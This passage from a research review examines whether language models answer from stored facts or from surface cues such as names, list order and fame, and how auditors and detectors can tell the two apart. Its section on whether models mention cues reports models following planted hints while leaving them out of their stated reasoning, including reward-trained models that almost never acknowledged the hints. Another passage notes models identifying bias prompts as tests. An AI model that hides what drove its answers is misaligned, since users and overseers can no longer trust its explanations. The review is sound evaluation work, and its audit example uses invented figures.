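The models with 32 billion weights used their numbers more when those numbers were accurate and stable across wordings, and when the two numbers were far apart. On a logarithmic scale, the average gap between the numbers was 0.79 standard deviations larger in case 1 than in case 3 for these models, but only about 0.04 larger for the smallest. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights were not selective in this way, which helps explain why larger models compared items better even when their numbers were no better.

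Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and cues. A simpler mechanism could also explain this result: models add the influence of their numbers to the influence of the cues, and larger models give their numbers more weight. A large gap between the numbers would then outweigh the cues without any strategic choice.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found this kind of addition in a different task. They asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, at distances from 10 metres to 100 km. The right answer is always to drive, because the car has to be there, so distance should make no difference. But the models' preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, and at 100 metres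 six of the seven models still said to walk.

Addition would also explain why position bias occurs mostly when two texts are close in quality, a pattern *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also found. When the texts are close, a small preference for one position is enough to decide between them.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

The researchers repeated the comparisons with three Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by almost as much. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a decisive influence in Qwen3-1.7B.

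Agreement remained far from complete, even though a model could have written down both numbers and compared them. In many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Some traces contained no reasoning, and others relied on the cues openly. In one trace, Qwen3-32B speculated that the Krka is longer than the Breg because it is famous for its waterfalls and "longer rivers can have more features like waterfalls".

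Reasoning could help a model recall a number or use one it would have recalled anyway. Lehmann and colleagues had the models give the numbers without reasoning, so their results can't distinguish between the two. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning does improve recall. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. Rare facts benefited most, with Gemini 3 Pro's recall rising by 20 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11 for those from popular ones.

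Some of this improvement doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Related facts in the model's actual reasoning helped further, apparently by making the answer easier to retrieve. But when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was much more likely to be wrong.

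Reasoning may not have this benefit if the model has nothing to recall. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion weights on economic choices that have no correct answer. Asking for an explanation first increased the estimated position bias in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B). In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the bias changed direction and became larger, although the same model had almost stopped responding to order when it reasoned first in Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons. A question about a person the model has never encountered is probably more like the economic choices than the questions about rivers, because reasoning can't retrieve a fact that isn't stored.

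### Do frontier models still do this?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Lehmann and colleagues' experiment using frontier models, which have certainly become better at using stored facts without writing them down. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on invented biographies until they could state every fact perfectly. The models still did barely better than chance at comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, unless they wrote out the values first. GPT-4 failed similar questions about real people.

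By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Euler's age at death without writing out any reasoning, and were right in all 128 attempts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports accuracies of 85.7% and 89.0% on a wider set of such sums. Opus saw each question five times, and Gemini's prompt included a count to 300 after the question, which gave the models more room for computation. The results show that models can combine stored facts, but they don't show whether models do so when a cue suggests a wrong answer, because these questions contain no such cue.

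The results are mixed when cues are available. In the multiple-choice popularity test described earlier, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6 points when all the wrong options were more famous than the right one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only slightly more, so reasoning helped o1-mini little, if at all.

Abdallah and colleagues also checked whether older open models knew the answers by having five of them answer the questions without options. On the questions they got right, the models then chose the right option only 52% of the time when all the wrong options were more famous. The models often failed to use facts they could recall, but fame may not be the main reason. The researchers give no score for the same questions with randomly drawn wrong options, and Llama-3-8B, which got 61% on the questions it knew, did about equally well overall with famous and random wrong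 options.

Li and colleagues tested frontier models on 100 everyday decisions like the one about the car wash. Each came in two versions, one where an unstated requirement rules out the easy option and a matched control where that requirement does not apply. Driving is necessary to get a car washed, for example, but not to buy a gift card at the car wash. The table shows how often each model, at its default reasoning settings, chose the option that meets the requirement.

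| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

These models seldom missed a requirement and more often applied one that wasn't there. A test with only the first version would have given Opus 4.6 a perfect score. GPT-5.4 still had the original weakness, choosing correctly only 47% of the time when an object had to be present, as the car does at a car wash. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues used the human ratings to select the questions, so the comparison is somewhat too favourable to people.

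The order of the options also affects even strong models when they reason. In Ebadian and colleagues' test with flawed experiments, several models reasoned for longer and were less confident when the sound design came second. The comparison included only pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders, so the effect would not show up in accuracy.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is the closest test of what happens when reasoning is switched off. It examined how three Claude models and a Qwen model evaluate sources with and without thinking. The way a source presented its evidence influenced the models in both modes, so reasoning had not removed their reliance on presentation. They were also no better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones in one mode than in the other. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested human cognitive biases in four model families and likewise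 found no advantage for reasoning models over comparable models without reasoning in any of them. It used only 30 items, so it could have missed a small difference.

Written reasoning therefore seems to help most when it brings a relevant fact into the text, and less when the model has to detect that a fact matters or that a polished source is unreliable. No one has tested whether Claude or Gemini would go back to choosing the more famous river with reasoning switched off.

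### Is the stated number the one the model uses?

All the evidence on internal consistency assumes that the number a model gives in one prompt is the number it has available in another, which may not be true. When asked for each height separately, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. This answer counts as inconsistent with the model's knowledge, even though the model did compare two heights.

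This problem could also produce some of the selectivity in larger models. When a model's numbers vary with the wording, the number the researchers recorded is less likely to be the one the model used to choose. Some choices based on numbers will then look like choices based on cues, particularly when the two items' numbers are close.

The scoring adds a smaller bias in the models' favor. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one closest to the truth, partly because models sometimes mentioned a year as well. The prompts asked for short answers, so replies with several numbers may have been rare.

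A model's comparisons are sometimes a better measure of what it has learned than the numbers it states directly. When Mozafari and colleagues asked about popularity, the models' comparisons followed the number of mentions in the training text more closely than the models' ratings did. The two studies may have had opposite results because river lengths appear in the training text as numbers, while popularity scores mostly do not.

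The objection largely does not apply to the effect of order. Whatever lengths a model uses for the Danube and the Nile, they imply the same answer whichever river the question names first. Order could matter only if it changed which lengths the model recalled, and that would still be a position effect.

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B on facts it demonstrably knew, after removing every person and place whose year or latitude it got wrong. Even with the best of ten wordings, the model compared only about 75% of birth or death years correctly, and 56% of latitudes. On a yes-or-no question, a model that used its facts half the time and otherwise guessed at random would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The same calculation suggests that the model used its facts only about 12% of the time for latitudes.

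El-Shangiti and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity along a direction that tracked birth years, which flipped its comparisons far more often than a random change did. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) had shown that a similar change alters the birth year a model states. Models therefore seem to use related information to state numbers and to make comparisons. But El-Shangiti and colleagues found the direction using comparisons that the model had answered correctly, so it may not have the same influence on comparisons the model got wrong.

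## Which tests show from outside that an answer rests on a cue?

Anyone who can send questions to a model can test whether its answers rest on surface cues, without access to its weights. Suppose someone asks a model which of two obscure candidates for judge used to be a prosecutor, and it names one. Six tests could help show where that answer came from.

| Test | Positive result | What it proves | What it leaves open |
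|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue and nothing else | The answer changes more often than it does when the prompt stays the same | The cue influences answers to this prompt | Which feature of the cue matters, and whether the model has also stored the fact |
| Remove the cue | The model abstains or starts to guess | The stable answer depended on the cue | Whether the model needed the missing words to recall a fact |
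| Set the cue against the truth | The model gives the wrong answer that the cue suggests | The cue outweighed anything the model had stored | Whether it had stored the fact at all |
| Replace the candidates with invented ones | The model still names one | The answer is not recall | Whether it is a guess or a cue-based answer, and which cue it follows |
| Show the options without the question | The model picks the right option more often than its position preferences explain | The options alone help to identify the answer | Whether the help comes from a surface cue or from knowledge of the subject |
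| Add relevant information | The effect of the cue shrinks | The cue changes fewer answers when the model has something else to go on | Whether the cue lost weight, or the new information made one answer very likely anyway |

### Changing, removing or contradicting a cue

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on pairs of applications for jobs, loans and university places that differed in one feature. They looked at the pairs where the decision flipped. If a feature has no influence, chance should flip about as many decisions in each direction. When they varied a sentence about a loan applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Over 2,500 pairs, that means about 93 more flips in their favour than against them.

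In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 points. Another model wrote the altered applications and sometimes changed more than the intended feature. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for problems like this.

Newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models shortlisted Black and white applicants at nearly the same rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points in favour of white applicants to 0.2 in favour of Black applicants. This rules out an average effect of 3 points for these models on this task. But the two studies also used different prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off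 where they could, so the age of the models may not explain the difference.

A name can signal sex, ethnicity, age and social class at once, so swapping one name for another does not show which of these mattered. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) recommends a factorial design, which independently varies several features that each have two possible values.

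Removing a cue can also show that a model did not need it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) describes Watson and colleagues' study of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims, in which models predicted the outcomes. The models could have relied on phrases that gave the result away, but their performance hardly fell when the researchers deleted those phrases, so the remaining text must have contained useful evidence.

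Hints that contradict the truth work best as a test on questions the model can answer. *CRoS* (2026) adds hints that suggest a wrong answer, and uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint. A switch to the hinted answer is then hard to attribute to missing knowledge. The questions are also open-ended, so the model rarely matches the hint by chance. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that switched from the right answer to another option at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time.

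Most research on the effect of added information has studied voters, as in the experiments that put candidates' occupations on the ballot. To check whether a cue has become less influential, researchers can compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages. If a better occupation only makes a candidate likely to win with either name, the effect of the name shrinks in percentage points but not in log-odds.

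### Subjects that do not exist

*PhantomBench* recombines parts of real names to make over 60,000 invented terms and things, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". The researchers discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text, then tested 21 models, the newest from 2025.

The models abstained more often on invented events, works and places when asked whether they existed than when a question assumed they did. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to abstain on 5% of them when asked whether they existed and on 80% when asked where they were or had happened. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 22% and 40%. An audit that only asks a model whether something exists will therefore miss many of the answers the model would invent in ordinary use.

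Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. On the questions about places, Qwen3-14B failed to abstain 16% of the time and Qwen3-32B 43%. Across models and question types, abstention on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare real subjects, but only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. This supports using invented subjects in place of obscure real people and places, which are hard to collect in large numbers.

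The name Melbourne Screams gives a model good reason to place the festival in Melbourne. *PhantomBench* would count both "Melbourne" and "Oslo" as hallucinations, and it doesn't record which cue the answer followed. Changing the name to "Toronto Screams" would help show whether the model is using the name or guessing. The model is using the name if its answer changes to Toronto, and guessing if its answer varies even when the name stays the same.

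Researchers can also try to remove the cue from the name. *MemoReason* (2026) generates fictional names with a prompt that instructs a model to reject anything that matches a real name in languages such as Italian or Arabic. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of Spanish politics, goes further by asking about a code, ES_POLITICIAN_CONTROL_QZ17, as well as three party leaders and two invented names. For each, it makes 20 requests, using five wordings of questions about recognition, party and role, ideology, and views on issues. If a model's answers about the invented names differed from its answers about the code, that would show that the names affect its answers even though it has no facts about either.

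Inventing a person is harder than inventing a festival, because an ordinary name nearly always belongs to someone. *PhantomBench* leaves people out. An auditor can reduce the problem by placing the invented person in an invented county, although a model may still describe a real person with the same name. In NameRank, Li and Shi instructed the judge model to reject facts about namesakes. The judge could use any of its knowledge to reject a claim but could credit a claim only after verifying it, so a plausible but unverified biography received no credit.

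### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options from three standard multiple-choice tests without the questions, which such tests normally assume people need to read. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored higher than a baseline that always picked the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points.

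They then tested whether memorised answer letters could explain the results. They showed the question with the right answer repeated under all four letters, so only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. Judging each option separately did not fully explain the results either, so the models seemed to be comparing options. The models could also sometimes work out a question close to the hidden one.

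Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models and read samples of their reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right from the options alone. Some of the reasoning used shallow cues. When the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belonged in a kitchen. This was correct, as the hidden question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong.

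More often, though, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. On the science test, the question a model inferred matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the correct answer and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. So a model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not always relying on a surface cue.

Ovcharov's test used 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, leaving 8,128. When shown only the options, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%, while most other models scored close to 25%.

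A preference for one letter can produce a score above 25% without any information from the options. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated

expected score from position = Σ (share of the model's answers at a position × share of right answers at that position)

Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. Those preferences alone would give it an expected score of 0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286. It scored 0.292, so its apparent skill at reading the options was almost entirely a preference for A. GPT-5.6 spread its answers evenly, and its position preferences explain only 25 of its 51.5 points.

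The remaining 26 points may reflect legal knowledge. For example, one question offers both "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions" as options. Only the first phrase comes from the Ukrainian civil code, and a lawyer might recognise it without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no sign that the models had memorised the exam, which has been public since 2024. Gemini could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it did no better on those questions when it had to answer from the options alone.

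By contrast, the same test on a set of Swiss law questions gave GPT-5.6 a score of 22.8% without the question, slightly below chance. The score was low because the options were references such as "i and iii", which contain nothing for the model to recognise.

Some researchers use this test to find flawed questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) has three strong models answer without the question and decides by majority vote whether the question contains a shortcut. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on those with shortcuts, so a correct answer alone does not show that a question contains a shortcut, and how the models reach the answer also matters. Ovcharov's results suggest that filters based only on correct answers need updating as models improve. Success without the question also does not prove that a model ignores the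 question when it has one, since GPT-5.6 scored about 96% with the questions visible.

The equivalent test for two unknown candidates is to show the model their names without the question and ask it to pick one. If it picks the same person then, when asked which one used to be a prosecutor, and when asked which one was not, its answer probably has little to do with whether either person was a prosecutor.

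### Does the model mention the cue?

The easiest test would be to ask for an explanation. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was unreliable for models such as GPT-3.5. They put cues to a particular answer in the prompt, and the models often followed the cue while giving other reasons, according to Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

Chua and Evans used a similar method on newer models. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer switched to D, they used another model to check whether the written reasoning described the professor's opinion as an influence on the answer, rather than just repeating it. The reasoning did so in 59% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, and in 7% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without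 that training. But when a user asked "Are you sure?" and the answer changed, hardly any model's reasoning described the question as an influence.

Some of the switches would have happened without the cue. Chua and Evans found that chance and small changes in wording switched 1–5% of answers, whereas the cues typically switched 10–30%. If random switches spread evenly over the other three options, chance could account for up to about one in six of the switches attributed to a weak cue, and an honest explanation of those would not mention the cue.

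Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still leave out the hint. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

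Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using versions of the same six hints. The table covers the five hint types that added text to the prompt.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged the hint when the answer switched |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% |
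| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different way of judging the same replies gave an average of 82.6%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The two studies therefore don't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

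Most of the acknowledgements were in the reasoning, not the final answer. A cruder keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing only because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

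These hints differ from the surface cues that matter on a ballot. A professor's opinion is a kind of evidence that a model can easily refer to, but being first in a list is no reason to choose an answer. Young's sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to first place, switched only 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3%), no more than Chua and Evans would expect from chance and wording.

Arcuschin and colleagues' work on applications comes closer. In the pairs where religion flipped Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its replies. It could instead describe the same level of debt as a serious concern in one version and acceptable in the other. The researchers reported only features that models cited in at most 30% of such replies, so this rate is not typical of all features.

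A model can also mention a cue that has little effect. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on what a name suggested about race. Of 30 features that influenced other models without being cited, 17 had no significant effect on Grok. A mention is therefore a reason to test a cue's influence, but a cue may need testing even if the model never mentions it.

### A worked audit

An audit could combine several of these tests, as in the following example, whose results are invented. A prompt gives only the names and parties of two fictional candidates for judge in an imaginary county, and asks which of them is more likely to support ending cash bail.

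The auditor varies four things about one candidate, X: list position (first or second), first-name gender, surname ethnicity (Hispanic or Anglo) and party (Democrat or Republican). The rival always has a male Anglo name and takes the other position and the other party. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. The auditor collects 100 answers to each and counts how many choose X.

| X's name | First, Democrat | First, Republican | Second, Democrat | Second, Republican |
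|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, Hispanic | 75 | 40 | 66 | 33 |
| Female, Anglo | 68 | 43 | 61 | 31 |
| Male, Hispanic | 70 | 35 | 58 | 32 |
| Male, Anglo | 64 | 37 | 60 | 27 |

To estimate the effect of order, the auditor counts the answers choosing X in the eight versions with X first and in the eight with X second. X gets 432 of 800 answers in the first group (54%) and 368 of 800 in the second (46%), so being first adds 8 percentage points. The other cues occur equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel out. Regrouping the same 16 counts gives the effects of the other three cues.

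| Comparison | Share choosing X | Effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second | 54.0% and 46.0% | +8.0 | 3 to 13 |
| Female or male name | 52.1% and 47.9% | +4.3 | −1 to 9 |
| Hispanic or Anglo surname | 51.1% and 48.9% | +2.3 | −3 to 7 |
| Democrat or Republican | 65.3% and 34.8% | +30.5 | 26 to 35 |

The party effect is large but may be reasonable, since a judge's party, unlike her place in the list, is some evidence of her views on bail. The results for gender and ethnicity are inconclusive because the intervals include both zero and effects big enough to matter.

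The versions must stay balanced. If the model refuses to answer mainly when X has a Hispanic name, the other cues no longer appear equally often in the prompts it does answer. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar problem in their data. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and white names in that comparison were attached to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

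They also added artificial biases of known size to check whether their method could detect them. When the added difference was 0.50 places in a ranking, the method measured 0.48, but it could not distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. The auditor could run the same check by switching a known share of the answers to X whenever X has a female name.

A prompt this bare may also look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran's candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties show neither that they were hiding a racial preference nor that they had none. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. With candidates of varying quality, they stopped giving ties and volunteered that description only 2% of the time. The auditor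 could likewise give both candidates realistic careers and balance these across the versions.

### How far 1,600 answers go

If about half the answers choose X, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 800 is

√(0.5 × 0.5/800 + 0.5 × 0.5/800) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 7 points. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points, like the one for first-listed candidates in California, would take about 17,400 answers per group.

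Differences between effects are even harder to detect. To learn whether a female name helps Democrats more than Republicans, the auditor has to split each group in half and compare two estimates. This doubles the standard error to 5 points, so the auditor could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent. Answers to the same template (a prompt in which only the names and other cues change) are not independent, because they share its wording and quirks. At a temperature of zero, repeating a request may add no information. Ovcharov sent 8,128 questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 twice through the same service and got the same answer to each question both times.

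Names cause the same problem. Suppose the chance of choosing X varies between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 8 points, because some sound older or more familiar. With k names per gender and m answers per name, the standard error of the gender effect is about

√(2 × (0.08²/k + 0.25/(k × m)))

The standard error is 8.4 points with two names per gender and 400 answers per name. It falls to 3.1 points with 40 names per gender and 20 answers per name, although both designs use 800 answers per gender. Collecting more answers per name would never bring the first design below 8 points. The auditor should therefore use many names and many templates, estimate each effect separately within each template, and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those estimates.

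Even a careful result applies only to the model as it was when it was tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models choose startups to invest in, and repeated the audit a year later. Only one of the four original models was still available under the same name. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four fifths as strongly as before. An audit report should give the date and, where the provider reveals it, the exact version of the model.

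### Was this answer based on the cue?

The audit shows that party influenced the answers on average, but not which particular answers it determined. The model chose X in about 65 of every 100 answers when X was a Democrat and in 35 when X was a Republican. Suppose each answer were matched with the one the model would have given if only the party labels had been swapped. At most 35 of the 65 choices could have stayed the same, so at least 30 of them (46%) depended on party. The averages are also consistent with all 65 depending on party, which would be the case if the 35 choices of X as a Republican all matched answers that rejected X as a Democrat.

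The range is even wider for order. When X was listed first, it was chosen 54 times, and at least 8 of those choices (15%), possibly all 54, depended on the order. Even if the average effect were zero, the order could still influence individual answers, because opposite changes cancel out.

Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays nearly the same. When Ovcharov sent the exam questions to Haiku through a different company's service, about one answer in 19 changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.2 points.

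To test whether a single answer depended on a cue, an auditor has to rerun the original prompt many times, then change one cue at a time and run each new version just as often. If the model chooses X in 98 of 100 runs with the original party labels and in 3 of 100 with the labels swapped, an original answer of X almost certainly depended on party. If the counts are 60 and 45, nobody can tell from outside whether the party labels changed that particular answer.

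## Do confidence scores and internal signals separate knowledge from cues?

Rerunning a prompt hundreds of times to check one answer is rarely practical. A quicker check would use signals produced along with the answer, such as the probabilities of its tokens or the activity in the model's layers. Researchers have built many detectors that use such signals, mostly to catch wrong answers. Distinguishing recalled answers from cue-based ones is a different task, and a detector can be good at one task and bad at the other.

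### What the usual detectors measure

The simplest detectors flag an answer when the model gave its tokens a low probability. Others put the same question to the model several times and count how often the most common answer comes up.

Counting exact answers has a flaw, because "Sweden" and "She was born in Sweden" look different but mean the same thing. In 2024, Farquhar and co-authors dealt with this by measuring disagreement between meanings, which they called semantic entropy. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested, a model writes five answers, and a second model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

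H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on activity recorded for questions whose answers they have already marked right or wrong.

The usual score for these detectors is the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

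In this invented example, a model is asked five times where each of three people was born. Entropy is in bits.

| Person | Five answers | Entropy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren, the author | Sweden five times | 0 | Recall |
| Birgitta Hallström, an unknown Minnesotan | Sweden five times | 0 | Cue |
| Robin Taylor, an unknown Canadian | Britain twice, the US twice, Australia once | 1.52 | Guess |

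Semantic entropy detects the guess about Taylor, but it doesn't distinguish the wrong answer about Hallström from the right one about Lindgren. Token probabilities don't distinguish them either if the model assigns "Sweden" a probability of 95% in both cases.

Measurements on real questions show the same weakness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold*, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B gave at least 95% probability. Agreement across repeated answers barely separated the right ones from the wrong ones (0.54 and 0.52). The way the remaining probability was spread over other tokens separated them somewhat better (0.69 and 0.73), so token probabilities can weakly signal an error even when the model is confident. But many of these errors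 may be falsehoods that the models learned from their training text rather than answers based on surface cues.

### Surnames that predict a birthplace

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the effect of a cue by controlling how well it predicted the answer. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about 5,000 of those. The models were not trained on anything about the other 10,000 people.

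Each surname had an assigned value, such as a city. A person got their surname's value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. With m possible cities, a surname's cue validity is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

The next table shows what an ideal model would do if it had learned this pattern perfectly but had never come across the person. The table assumes 100 possible cities.

| ρ | Probability of the surname's city | Entropy in bits | Chance that ten answers all agree |
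|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6.6 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 4.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 0.1 | 91% |

For a person it has memorised, the same model would have a probability near 100% and an entropy near zero. At ρ = 0, people it has memorised are easy to tell apart from people it hasn't. At ρ = 0.9, the probability is 90% for people it hasn't memorised and nearly 100% for those it has, a difference that small irregularities in a real model's probabilities can easily hide.

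The actual experiment supported this. Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training texts and 2,000 invented people, each created by changing the middle name of someone in those texts. They tried five detectors: perplexity (a measure based on token probabilities), two entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most had become unreliable by ρ = 0.9. As ρ rose, the models more often named the city associated with the surname. The results were similar for SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on the biographies mixed with ordinary web text.

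The wording of a question can also be a cue. In another version, Wang and colleagues tied one attribute to a particular wording. Perplexity had an almost perfect AUROC (about 1) without this link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

The main test makes the detectors look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the strangers have no real birthplace and every answer about them counts as a hallucination. If the strangers had come from the same population as the known people, the surname's city would have been right nine times out of ten at ρ = 0.9. In the earlier quiz about Swedish-sounding names, the model answered "Sweden" for 600 people it knew nothing about and was right for 510 of them. A detector of cue-based answers should flag all 600, while a detector of errors should flag only the 90 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues' test measures how well detectors find cue-based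 answers, but people usually buy or build detectors to find errors.

### Training the models to refuse

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to abstain by adding questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. The names of unseen and known people followed the same distribution, so the type of name did not indicate when to refuse. The team then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones.

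As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had been trained on, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The loss of accuracy suggests that if a model infers a known person's birthplace from her surname, training it to refuse questions about strangers may also suppress its answer about her, because it processes both kinds of question in much the same way.

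Even at ρ = 0, training these models to refuse questions about some attributes did not make them refuse questions about the others. Commercial chat models can decline many kinds of questions about an unknown person, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

### GPT-5 and the computer scientist

Nobody knows ρ for real facts. As a substitute, Wang and colleagues measured how often things appear together on Wikipedia. They put SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B ten times each, took the most common answer, and calculated

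J = articles that mention both the question's and the answer's subjects ÷ articles that mention either

If 300 articles mention one, 200 mention the other and 50 mention both, J is 50/450, or 0.11.

As J rose, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers used GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 through an API, so they ran the full set of detectors only on the two smaller models. On those two, every detector did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance on the fifth of answers with the highest J.

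When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on a general link between the profession and the ACM. But Adve's name also appears with the ACM more often than with the Academy (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the model may have relied on something it had learned about her.

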